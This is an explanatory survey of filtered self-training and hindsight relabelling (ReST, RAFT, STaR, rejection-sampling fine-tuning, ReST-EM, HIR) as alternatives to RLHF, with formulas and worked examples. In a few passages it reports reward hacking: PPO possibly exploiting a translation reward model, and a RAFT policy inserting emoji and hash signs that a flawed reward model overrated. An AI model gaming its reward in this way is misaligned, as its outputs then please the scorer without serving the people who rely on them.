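# Filtered self-training and hindsight relabelling as alternatives to preference-based reinforcement learning for language models

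## What preference-based reinforcement learning does, and which parts the alternatives drop

Filtered self-training and hindsight relabelling are two ways to improve a language model by training it further on its own outputs. In filtered self-training, a developer samples outputs from the model, keeps those that score well and trains the model on them. In hindsight relabelling, the developer keeps an output whatever its quality, but replaces the original instruction with one that the output satisfies. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a form of filtered self-training called ReST. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a form of hindsight relabelling called hindsight instruction relabelling, or HIR.

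Both groups offered their method as a simpler substitute for preference-based reinforcement learning, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a second network to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. ReST and HIR remove different parts of this procedure.

### The model as a policy, and supervised fine-tuning

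A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. For a given prompt, the model gives each possible output a probability, and researchers in reinforcement learning call such a rule a policy.

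Supervised fine-tuning takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with outputs and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. It does so by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The three-token output above has a loss of 1.02. If training raises the probability of each token to 0.9, the probability of the output rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.32. Since probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other outputs falls by the same amount that this one gains, but the loss doesn't specify any particular output to avoid. The formula also doesn't depend on whether a person or the model wrote $y$, and both filtering and relabelling use this to train the model on its own outputs.

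### From human comparisons to a reward model

Most later work takes as its reference point the version of RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team ran supervised fine-tuning on a set of about 13,000 prompts. For a further set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data is noisy.

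A reward model is a network that developers train on such comparisons to give any output a numerical score, $r_\phi(x, y)$. The InstructGPT team built theirs from a language model by replacing the final layer, which normally produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. As Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, set it out, the probability that people prefer output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

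$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer $y_w$, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Because each comparison stays within one prompt, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes nothing, even if the constant differs between prompts. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a score of 3 means the same thing on two different prompts, which matters for any method that applies one fixed threshold to all outputs.

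Some tasks need no reward model because a program called a verifier can check the output, for example by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. A scorer is anything that judges outputs, whether a reward model, a verifier or a person.

### The PPO loop and the KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer wants a policy that scores highly on it without straying too far from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. The standard objective puts both wishes in one expression, to be maximised:

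$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over outputs sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. One reason for this penalty is that the reward model is reliable only on the sort of text it saw in training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs from deviating drastically from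 that text.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that the InstructGPT team and many after them used to pursue this objective. It runs as a loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample outputs from the current policy. No human labels enter here; InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this stage had none.
2. Score each finished output with the reward model, and subtract a KL penalty at every token.
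3. At each token, compare the reward that followed with the reward that a value network predicted. The value network is a further trained network that estimates, from an unfinished output, how much reward is still to come. The difference is the advantage $A_t$, which is positive where things went better than predicted.
4. Update the policy so that tokens with positive advantage become more probable and tokens with negative advantage less so, and update the value network's predictions.
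5. Start again with fresh samples from the updated policy.

The word "proximal" refers to a limit on step 4. PPO works with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's new probability and its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big[\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big]$$

Once a token with positive advantage has become more probable by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. The same holds in reverse for tokens with negative advantage, which limits how much a single batch can change the policy.

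This training takes a lot of compute and memory because it uses four networks: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value network. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts three for PPO because it leaves out the reward model. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematics model, the value network is typically about as large as the policy. It is also awkward to train, since the reward model usually scores only the last token while the value network has to make a prediction at every token.

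That complaint led the DeepSeek team to develop group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs and calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group mean replaces the value network. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this leaves only two copies of the language model in memory, apart from the scorer.

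Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes further by training the policy directly on the comparison pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ in place of the reward model's score. In its standard offline form, the pairs stay fixed throughout training, and DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a sampling loop.

### Feedback, reward model, value network, online loop

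Zhang and colleagues present HIR as a step towards a family of "reward-free" approaches. The term is easy to misread because it could mean that any of four things is missing.

All the methods here use feedback, which is any information about which outputs are good. HIR has a feedback function that compares the model's answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues write this function as $\mathcal{R}$, the usual symbol for a reward. But HIR has no reward model, meaning a network trained to produce the feedback. PPO can also run without one. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave PPO a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other, without using human preferences.

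The value network predicts an output's score before the output is finished, which makes the updates less erratic. The online sampling loop determines where the training text comes from and when it is generated. DeepSeek's GRPO run updated the policy once after each round of sampling. Gulcehre and colleagues instead generated a large batch, scored it once, stored the scores, and trained for 500,000 gradient steps at each of several filtering thresholds before sampling again.

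ReST as published still uses a learned reward model to score its samples, and Gulcehre and colleagues call it "an RLHF algorithm". It drops the online loop and, in its basic version, the value network. Terminology is unsettled. Winata and colleagues classify ReST as an online method, among "SFT-like" algorithms, because it samples from its own policy. Gulcehre and colleagues describe its stages as offline because training within a stage needs no new samples. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference that matters for compute is how much training each batch of samples supports.

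| Method | Feedback | Trained reward model | Value network | Online sampling loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST, as published | Human preferences, by way of a reward model | Yes | No; one variant has one | No; a new batch before each set of filtering and training steps |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Verifier | No | No | No; one batch from the starting model |
| HIR | Scripted feedback function with access to the known answers | No | No | No continuous loop; rounds of sampling and training alternate |
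| DPO, standard form | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected output | No | No | No |
| PPO in RLHF | Human comparisons, by way of a reward model | Yes; a verifier can take its place where answers are checkable | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO | Reward model or verifier | In the original version; a verifier can take its place | No | Yes |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in the second row, is a single round of filtered self-training. It samples several outputs per prompt, keeps those with correct answers, and fine-tunes the model on them.

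The table has no column for the frozen reference policy, but the methods differ there too. PPO, GRPO and DPO all use one. Neither HIR nor the basic version of ReST has a KL penalty. For ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original human-written examples in the training mixture to limit how far the policy moved.

### One prompt, four answers

*DeepSeekMath* offers a convenient way to line these methods up. Each takes sampled outputs and pushes the log-probability of their tokens up or down, and what differs is the weight on the push. Supervised fine-tuning gives every output in its dataset a weight of 1. Take the prompt "Pencils come in packs of three at £2 a pack. What do twelve pencils cost?", and suppose the model produces four answers, with these invented scores:

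| Output | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A: four packs, so £8, with clear working | 1 | 0.90 |
| B: £8, with muddled working | 1 | 0.60 |
| C: five packs, so £10, neatly explained | 0 | 0.75 |
| D: £24, no working | 0 | 0.10 |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on A and B with weight 1 and ignores the rest. ReST, which uses a learned scorer, trains on A and C at a threshold of 0.7, and only on A when the threshold rises to 0.8. The wrong answer C passes the first threshold because the reward model rewards its presentation, so the error comes from the scorer rather than from ReST's training step.

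HIR trains on all four outputs. It pairs A and B with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and C and D with "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". Its supervised loss raises the probability of each output under its paired instruction.

DPO needs a comparison between responses. If a labeller prefers response A to response C, the method raises the probability of A and lowers that of C. Both changes are scaled by the same weight, which shrinks as the policy learns to favour A over C. Responses B and D don't affect training until someone compares them too.

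PPO and GRPO use all four parts, and they make some outputs more likely and others less likely. The verifier's rewards have a group mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1. With the reward model's scores, the advantages of A, B, C and D become +1.04, +0.04, +0.54 and −1.62, so C becomes more likely and B hardly changes. PPO doesn't compare outputs within a group. If its value network predicts 0.5 at the start of the output and the verifier supplies the reward, then in the simplest form of the estimate the first token of A gets an advantage of +0.5 and the first token of C gets −0.5, before the KL penalty. Later tokens get different values as the prediction changes.

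Suppose the verifier rejects all four. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has nothing to train on. GRPO's advantages are all zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term then produces a gradient. PPO still lowers the probability of all four answers if its value network had predicted a reward above zero. HIR has four training examples, each with the instruction to generate a wrong answer.

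## Filtered self-training step by step

Filtered self-training combines two older ideas. One is classical self-training, which goes back at least to 1965, where a model labels unlabelled data and then trains on its own labels. Researchers have since used it in image recognition, protein folding and translation. In its plain form, nothing outside the model checks the labels, so the model can train on its own mistakes.

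Expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017, adds search as a source of improvement. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes it as two alternating steps. A search procedure finds better outputs than the policy would produce alone, and the policy then trains to imitate them. The improved policy gives the next search a better starting point. Filtered self-training keeps this alternation but usually replaces the search with plain sampling and a scorer.

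### The Grow and Improve steps

ReST starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples. Gulcehre and colleagues then run two nested loops. The outer one, Grow, produces text, and the inner one, Improve, trains on it:

1. **Grow.** For every prompt in the training set, sample $N$ outputs from the current policy. Add them to the human-written examples to form a dataset $\mathcal{D}_g$.
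2. **Score.** Run the reward model once over everything in $\mathcal{D}_g$ and store the scores.
3. **Improve.** Choose a threshold $\tau_1$ above the average score in $\mathcal{D}_g$. Drop every example that doesn't exceed it, and fine-tune on the rest until the reward on held-out prompts stops rising.
4. **Improve again.** Raise the threshold, filter the same stored dataset, and fine-tune the policy from the previous step at a lower learning rate. Repeat up to the highest threshold.
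5. **Return to step 1** and sample a new dataset from the final policy.

In its basic version, each Improve step minimises the supervised loss with a filter in front of it:

$$J(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[\mathbb{1}[R(x,y) > \tau_i]\, \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the score $R(x,y)$ exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so training is ordinary fine-tuning on only the examples that score above the threshold. The first threshold is higher than the average score because a policy that imitates above-average outputs should score above the old average.

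To illustrate the rising threshold with invented numbers, suppose the model has produced 100 translations of one sentence, of which 40 score above 0.7, 22 above 0.8, seven above 0.9 and one above 0.95. The first Improve step trains on the 40 translations above 0.7, and the fourth trains only on the one above 0.95. A harder sentence whose best translation scores 0.68 contributes nothing to any of these steps.

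The data therefore gets better and scarcer at the same time. Language models overfit small datasets quickly, so Gulcehre and colleagues start each Improve step from the previous policy and lower the learning rate as the dataset shrinks. A lower learning rate makes each training step change the model's weights less.

The human-written examples stay in the mix to guard against model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety that can result from repeatedly training a model on its own output. Their influence on the policy is limited, however. They have to pass the same threshold as the model's examples, so fewer of them remain each time it rises. With 100 sampled translations for each human one, they also make up only about 1% of the dataset before filtering, if the mixture follows the raw counts.

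Reusing one set of samples for several Improve steps avoids most of the computation needed for generation. Generation is slow because a model has to write an output token by token, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished output at once. In one of the experiments below, Gulcehre and colleagues generated 16 million translations and ran four Improve steps on them. Generating a new set of that size for every step would have required 64 million. The drawback is that the later steps train on samples from an earlier policy, which are worse than those the improved policy would produce.

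### The translation experiments

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation because good automatic scorers already existed there. Their policies were dedicated translation networks, the smallest of them a "tiny" version of the standard architecture, and not general-purpose chat models. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Direction | Samples per sentence | Size of generated dataset | Improve steps |
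|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT 2014 | German to English | 100 | 16 million | 5 |
| WMT 2020 | Chinese to English | 25 | 890 million | 4 |
| Web Domain (internal to Google) | English to Chinese | 1,000 | 3 million | 2 |

Gulcehre and colleagues used a reward from Metric X, a network trained on human judgements of translations. They chose a reference-free version, which compares a translation only with the source sentence, not with a human translation. Such a scorer can reward a translation for being better than the human one, but it is also easier to exploit. When they tested it on hand-made cases, repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score regardless of the translation's quality.

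"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and took the thresholds from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A threshold of 0 keeps the whole dataset. Runs with fewer steps skipped the lower values. On all three datasets, every Improve step raised the average reward on validation sentences. A second Grow step, followed by more Improve steps, added 5.3 points on IWSLT and 0.8 on Web Domain, with the reward reported on a scale of 0 to 100.

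For IWSLT they also ran PPO as a comparison:

| Method | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |

(Gulcehre and colleagues list 16 million samples for the supervised baseline too, although they describe it as trained only on the original human translations.)

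The second and fourth rows isolate the effect of filtering, because both models started from the same samples. Training on all of them gained one point over the baseline, and filtering them with rising thresholds gained another 5.9. ReST with a single Grow step beat PPO by 6.2 points with two thirds as many samples, but the ReST score of 83.1 took a third more samples than PPO had.

PPO's score on BLEU, an older measure of word overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points on the validation set, while ReST's didn't change. Gulcehre and colleagues read this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates. But PPO gained only 0.7 points of reward over the baseline, so if it was exploiting the reward model, the effect was small. A poorly tuned run would look much the same. The comparison covers one PPO configuration on one small translation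 task, so it seems unwise to treat the 6.2-point gap as a measure of ReST against PPO in general.

ReST can use other losses in the Improve step. Gulcehre and colleagues tried several from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, including some that train a value network. The plain likelihood loss reached the highest reward, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of training a value network on sparse rewards. They also tried methods that train the policy on outputs labelled with their reward, so that a developer can later request a high-reward output, but found no notable improvement over the supervised baseline.

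All these scores come from the reward model that did the filtering. To check them, human raters were shown a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised baseline and one from a ReST variant, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant beat the baseline, but the variants ranked differently by human score than by reward. A variant with a value network and a KL penalty did well with the raters despite its lower reward. Raters also gave higher scores after one Grow step than after two, even though the second step increased the reward.

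This makes the 83.1 in the table much less impressive, because human judgement doesn't support the second Grow step that produced it. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the text it had started with. The reward model's training data had consisted mostly of good translations, and the model's scores varied widely on translations that people rated 3 or lower. They suggest updating the reward model between Grow steps with new human ratings of the latest policy's outputs, but leave this for future work.

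### Choosing which samples to keep

ReST applies one threshold to all prompts, although a reward model's scores may not be comparable between prompts. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for reward ranked fine-tuning, avoids this problem by ranking outputs only against others for the same prompt. It draws a batch of 2,048 prompts, samples $K$ outputs for each, and fine-tunes the current model on the highest-scoring output for each prompt. It then repeats the process with a new batch and the updated model until the reward stops rising.

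Here $K$ takes the place of the threshold. Starting from a chat model with an average reward of 0.77, Dong and colleagues reached 2.18 with $K = 8$, 2.25 with $K = 16$ and 2.33 with $K = 32$. The returns shrink for a mathematical reason. If rewards are bounded by $B$, then the best of $K$ samples can exceed the average sample by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log K}$$

in expectation. Going from 8 samples to 32 costs four times as much generation and raises this ceiling by only 29%. Dong and colleagues give this as their reason for running many rounds with a moderate $K$.

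RAFT always keeps one output per prompt, even if all $K$ are bad, whereas a fixed threshold would discard them all. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried ranking within each prompt, by keeping the top few per cent of translations for each sentence. For translation, the results were similar to those with a single threshold, and they improved little once the cut-off passed the 90th percentile.

Dong and colleagues also describe a variant that samples one output for each prompt and keeps the top $1/K$ of the whole batch. This uses samples more efficiently, but it again compares outputs across prompts, which they call meaningless for reward models of this kind, so they didn't use it in their main experiments. Gulcehre and colleagues are referring to this variant when they call RAFT a special case of ReST, with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold at a fixed quantile. Even with a fixed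 quantile, the score needed to reach the top tenth rises as the policy improves. RAFT's threshold therefore rises as new outputs are sampled, while ReST also raises its threshold within a single batch.

Gulcehre and colleagues found that several Improve steps with rising thresholds gained more reward than one. They used the same samples for both, so it remains open whether spending the later steps' compute on new samples would have gained more.

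Both teams point out that a developer can read the filtered data before training on it. Dong and colleagues had reason to do so, because an early version of their reward model gave higher scores to responses containing emoji and hash signs, and the policy soon began inserting them at random. They noticed the problem because the diversity of the filtered dataset was dropping fast, and they fixed it by cleaning or deleting the affected samples.

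### STaR and the problems a model can't solve

When a verifier scores every output 0 or 1, any threshold between the two keeps the same outputs, so a second Improve step on the same data would filter out nothing new. It then matters more how to handle problems with no correct sample, how many solutions to keep for the rest, and which model to fine-tune.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took on the unsolved problems. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is older than ReST and needs only questions with known answers. The model supplies the reasoning, which they call a rationale, in a loop:

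1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then a question, and have it write a rationale and an answer. It decodes greedily, always taking the most probable next token, so each question gets one attempt.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask again. If the new rationale reaches that answer, keep it, but delete the hint from the stored prompt.
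4. Fine-tune the original pre-trained model on everything kept, and use the result for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalisation. Without it, the loop stalls because the model trains only on questions it already answers correctly. Like hindsight relabelling, rationalisation uses a changed prompt to turn failures into training data. In STaR, the model writes under the changed prompt and trains under the original, while in hindsight relabelling it does the reverse.

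The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer choices, GPT-J scored 36.6% when shown worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalisation and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without rationalisation and 10.7% with it.

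Rationalisation barely helped on GSM8K, where it supplied training examples for only 0.5% of the questions. It helped much more with whole-number addition, where the model learned sums of several lengths at once instead of generally having to master one length before making progress on the next. With rationalisation, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. Singh and colleagues later left rationalisation out of their method because in early tests it produced many more false positives, which are right answers with wrong reasoning.

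Zelikman and colleagues found that their models got worse when they tried a more obvious way to get solutions to hard problems, which is to sample more often and more randomly. They raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, and more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. On arithmetic, the working turned into nonsense.

STaR also discards the wrong answers that a hint can't repair. A successor, V-STaR, uses both right and wrong solutions to train a verifier, which then picks among the model's answers at test time. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that V-STaR improves test accuracy by 4% to 17% on common code and mathematics benchmarks. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, and notes that STaR often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether the model is right.

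### One round with many samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses an approach that failed for STaR. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, first fine-tuned a model on GSM8K's 7,473 human-written solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions per question from it at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded any with a wrong answer or a calculation that failed a check in Python. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations, added these to the human solutions, and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the combined set.

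The check on calculations and the earlier fine-tuning may explain why random sampling worked here and not for STaR. The check removes solutions that reach the right answer through bad arithmetic, and the models were much better at these problems to begin with.

| Model | Accuracy after fine-tuning on human solutions | Accuracy after rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Correct samples per question, out of 100 | Distinct solutions per question |
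|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The last two columns matter most. The 33B model produced the most correct samples but gained nothing, because nearly all of them repeated the same few solutions. Yuan and colleagues attribute this repetition to overfitting, as the model had largely memorised the human solutions to the same questions. When they trained on all the correct samples without removing duplicates, accuracy was about the same as with one copy of each, and training took much longer. They conclude that improvement depends on how many different ways to solve a problem the model sees.

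The number of distinct solutions grows slowly as more samples are drawn. For LLaMA 7B, three samples per question gave an average of 1.44 distinct solutions, 25 gave 2.93 and 100 gave 5.25. Sampling also takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. For the 7B models, it took about 10 GPU hours, compared with 0.6 for fine-tuning on the human solutions. Both are small next to the 82,000 GPU hours used to pre-train the first LLaMA 7B.

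Pooling samples from several models increased variety more. The four smaller models together produced 12.84 distinct solutions per question, and fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them raised its accuracy to 49.3%. Fine-tuning the 33B model on a pool that also included its own samples raised its accuracy to 57.9%. The four-model pool did not improve a 65B model.

Strictly, a 7B model that learns from a 13B model's solutions is not training itself. Part of its gain is distillation, the transfer of ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. Other teams also found that a stronger model's samples helped. Dong and colleagues used RAFT to train a 2.7B model, which reached a reward of 0.21 when trained on its own samples and 0.74 when trained on samples from a 7B model. By 2025 the definition of rejection-sampling fine-tuning had shifted. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes it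 as a widely used method in which a teacher such as GPT-4 writes the solutions. Results from that version of the method are weak evidence of whether a model can improve by training on its own output.

### ReST-EM and restarting from the base model

Singh and colleagues again trained models on their own samples, this time with larger models and harder problems. Their method, ReST-EM, is named after expectation-maximisation, the statistical framework from which they derive it. In each round, the current model generates many solutions per problem, a verifier scores them 0 or 1, and the team fine-tunes on the correct ones.

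It differs from ReST in two ways besides the binary reward. First, the training set contains no human-written solutions, since these may not be the best text to learn from and may not exist for a new task. Second, every round fine-tunes the original pre-trained base model, whereas ReST continues from the previous policy. The improved model only generates the data for the next round. Restarting from the base model partly serves the same purpose as the human examples in ReST, because errors and quirks can reach the next model only through solutions that pass the verifier.

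Singh and colleagues also kept at most ten solutions per problem, out of 32 sampled for each mathematics problem and 64 for each coding problem. Without this cap, easy problems, where nearly every sample is correct, would have dominated the training set.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM as a single approach. The steps are indeed nearly the same, and the differences lie in the settings:

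| Method | Outputs kept | Model that each round fine-tunes | Human-written outputs in the training set | Rounds of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | All above a rising threshold | Previous policy | Yes, if they pass the threshold | One or two in the experiments |
| RAFT | Best of $K$ for each prompt | Previous policy | No | Until the reward levels off |
| STaR | One correct rationale per question, with a hint if needed | Original pre-trained model | No; a few appear in the prompt | Until accuracy levels off |
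| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Every correct solution with distinct equations | Original pre-trained model | Yes | One |
| ReST-EM | Up to ten correct solutions per problem | Original pre-trained model | No | Up to three |

The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models on two benchmarks. MATH consists of competition math problems, with 7,500 for training. APPS is a set of programming tasks with tests, and the team used its introductory level, which has 2,342 training problems. On MATH, ReST-EM raised test accuracy by 5.94 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 points for the largest, PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points.

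Singh and colleagues contrast this with the 33B model that gained nothing from its own samples on GSM8K, and say that their method helps larger models more. Differences of 0.4 and 0.8 points are weak evidence of a trend, especially since training on 4,000 problems in another experiment did slightly worse than training on 2,000. They attribute that result to variation between runs, but lacked the resources to repeat the experiment. A safer reading is that the gains don't vanish with size, plausibly because the first samples came from a base model that had only seen a few worked examples in its prompt, rather than from a model that had just memorised a solution to every training question.

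Fine-tuning on the model's solutions also beat fine-tuning on the human solutions that come with the benchmarks, by a wide margin for PaLM 2-L. The comparison was uneven, because there were up to ten model-written solutions per problem and usually only one human-written one. Singh and colleagues therefore took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems with at least one correct model solution and trained once on a single human solution for each, and once on a single model solution picked at random. Training on the model's solutions still gave better results. They suggest that this is because those solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. The test leaves out the third of the problems that the model never solved, for which only human solutions exist.

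Only the first few rounds helped. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%, so the gain from repeated rounds didn't come from extra sampling alone. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made results worse. The likely cause is overfitting, since accuracy on the training problems kept rising throughout and APPS has less than a third as many problems as MATH.

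ReST-EM also improved PaLM 2-L's pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ samples solves. Singh and colleagues found a gain at every $k$ they tried, usually largest at $k = 1$. When they took the most common answer among 64 samples, ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH from 44.0% to 48.8%.

The evidence for restarting from the base model each round comes from tasks outside the training set. Singh and colleagues found that both versions scored similarly on APPS, which they were trained on, but the version that restarted did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Training on MATH also raised scores on GSM8K. Neither the mathematics model nor the coding model showed any major loss on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks. After training PaLM 2-L on MATH, the team tested it on the 2023 Hungarian school-leaving examination in mathematics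 and marked its answers by hand. Of the models they compared, only GPT-4 scored higher.

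## What filtering does to the model's distribution of outputs

ReST, RAFT and ReST-EM all fine-tune a model on outputs selected by a scorer. If the model could fit those outputs perfectly, a short calculation would give its new distribution from the old one. Real training doesn't achieve a perfect fit, but the calculation still gives the distribution that training moves towards and how far that distribution is from the starting model's.

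### Restricting and renormalising

Take a single prompt $x$ and let $A$ be the set of outputs that the scorer accepts. The old policy produces an accepted output with probability $p$, the pass rate. Sampling from the old policy and throwing away the rejects leaves samples from

$$q(y\mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,/\,p & \text{if } y\in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With unlimited samples, the supervised loss equals the entropy of $q$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Training can't change the entropy, so the loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta = q$, which is the old distribution restricted to accepted outputs and rescaled to sum to one.

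Every accepted output has become more probable by the same factor, $1/p$, so the KL divergence from the old policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_{y\in A} q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{1}{p} = -\log p$$

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers with rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and the old policy usually gives the worst one:

| Policy | $y_1$ (reward 0.2) | $y_2$ (0.5) | $y_3$ (0.8) | $y_4$ (1.0) | Mean reward | KL from old policy, in nats |
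|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.61 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

(A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.)

Filtering does not change the relative probabilities of the answers it accepts, even when their rewards differ. At a threshold of 0.7, $y_3$ is still three times as likely as $y_4$, although $y_4$ has the higher reward.

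If the aim is never to produce a rejected answer, no policy can do this while staying closer to the old one than $q$ does. Any other distribution over the accepted answers has a divergence of $-\log p$ plus its own divergence from $q$. If the aim is a higher average reward, there are cheaper ways to get it. The KL-penalised objective of RLHF has a known optimum, which multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its reward:

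$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is tuned to match filtering's mean reward of 0.64, this policy has a KL divergence from the original model of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for filtering. It still gives the worst answer 19% of the time, but it gives the best one 20% of the time, compared with 10% after filtering.

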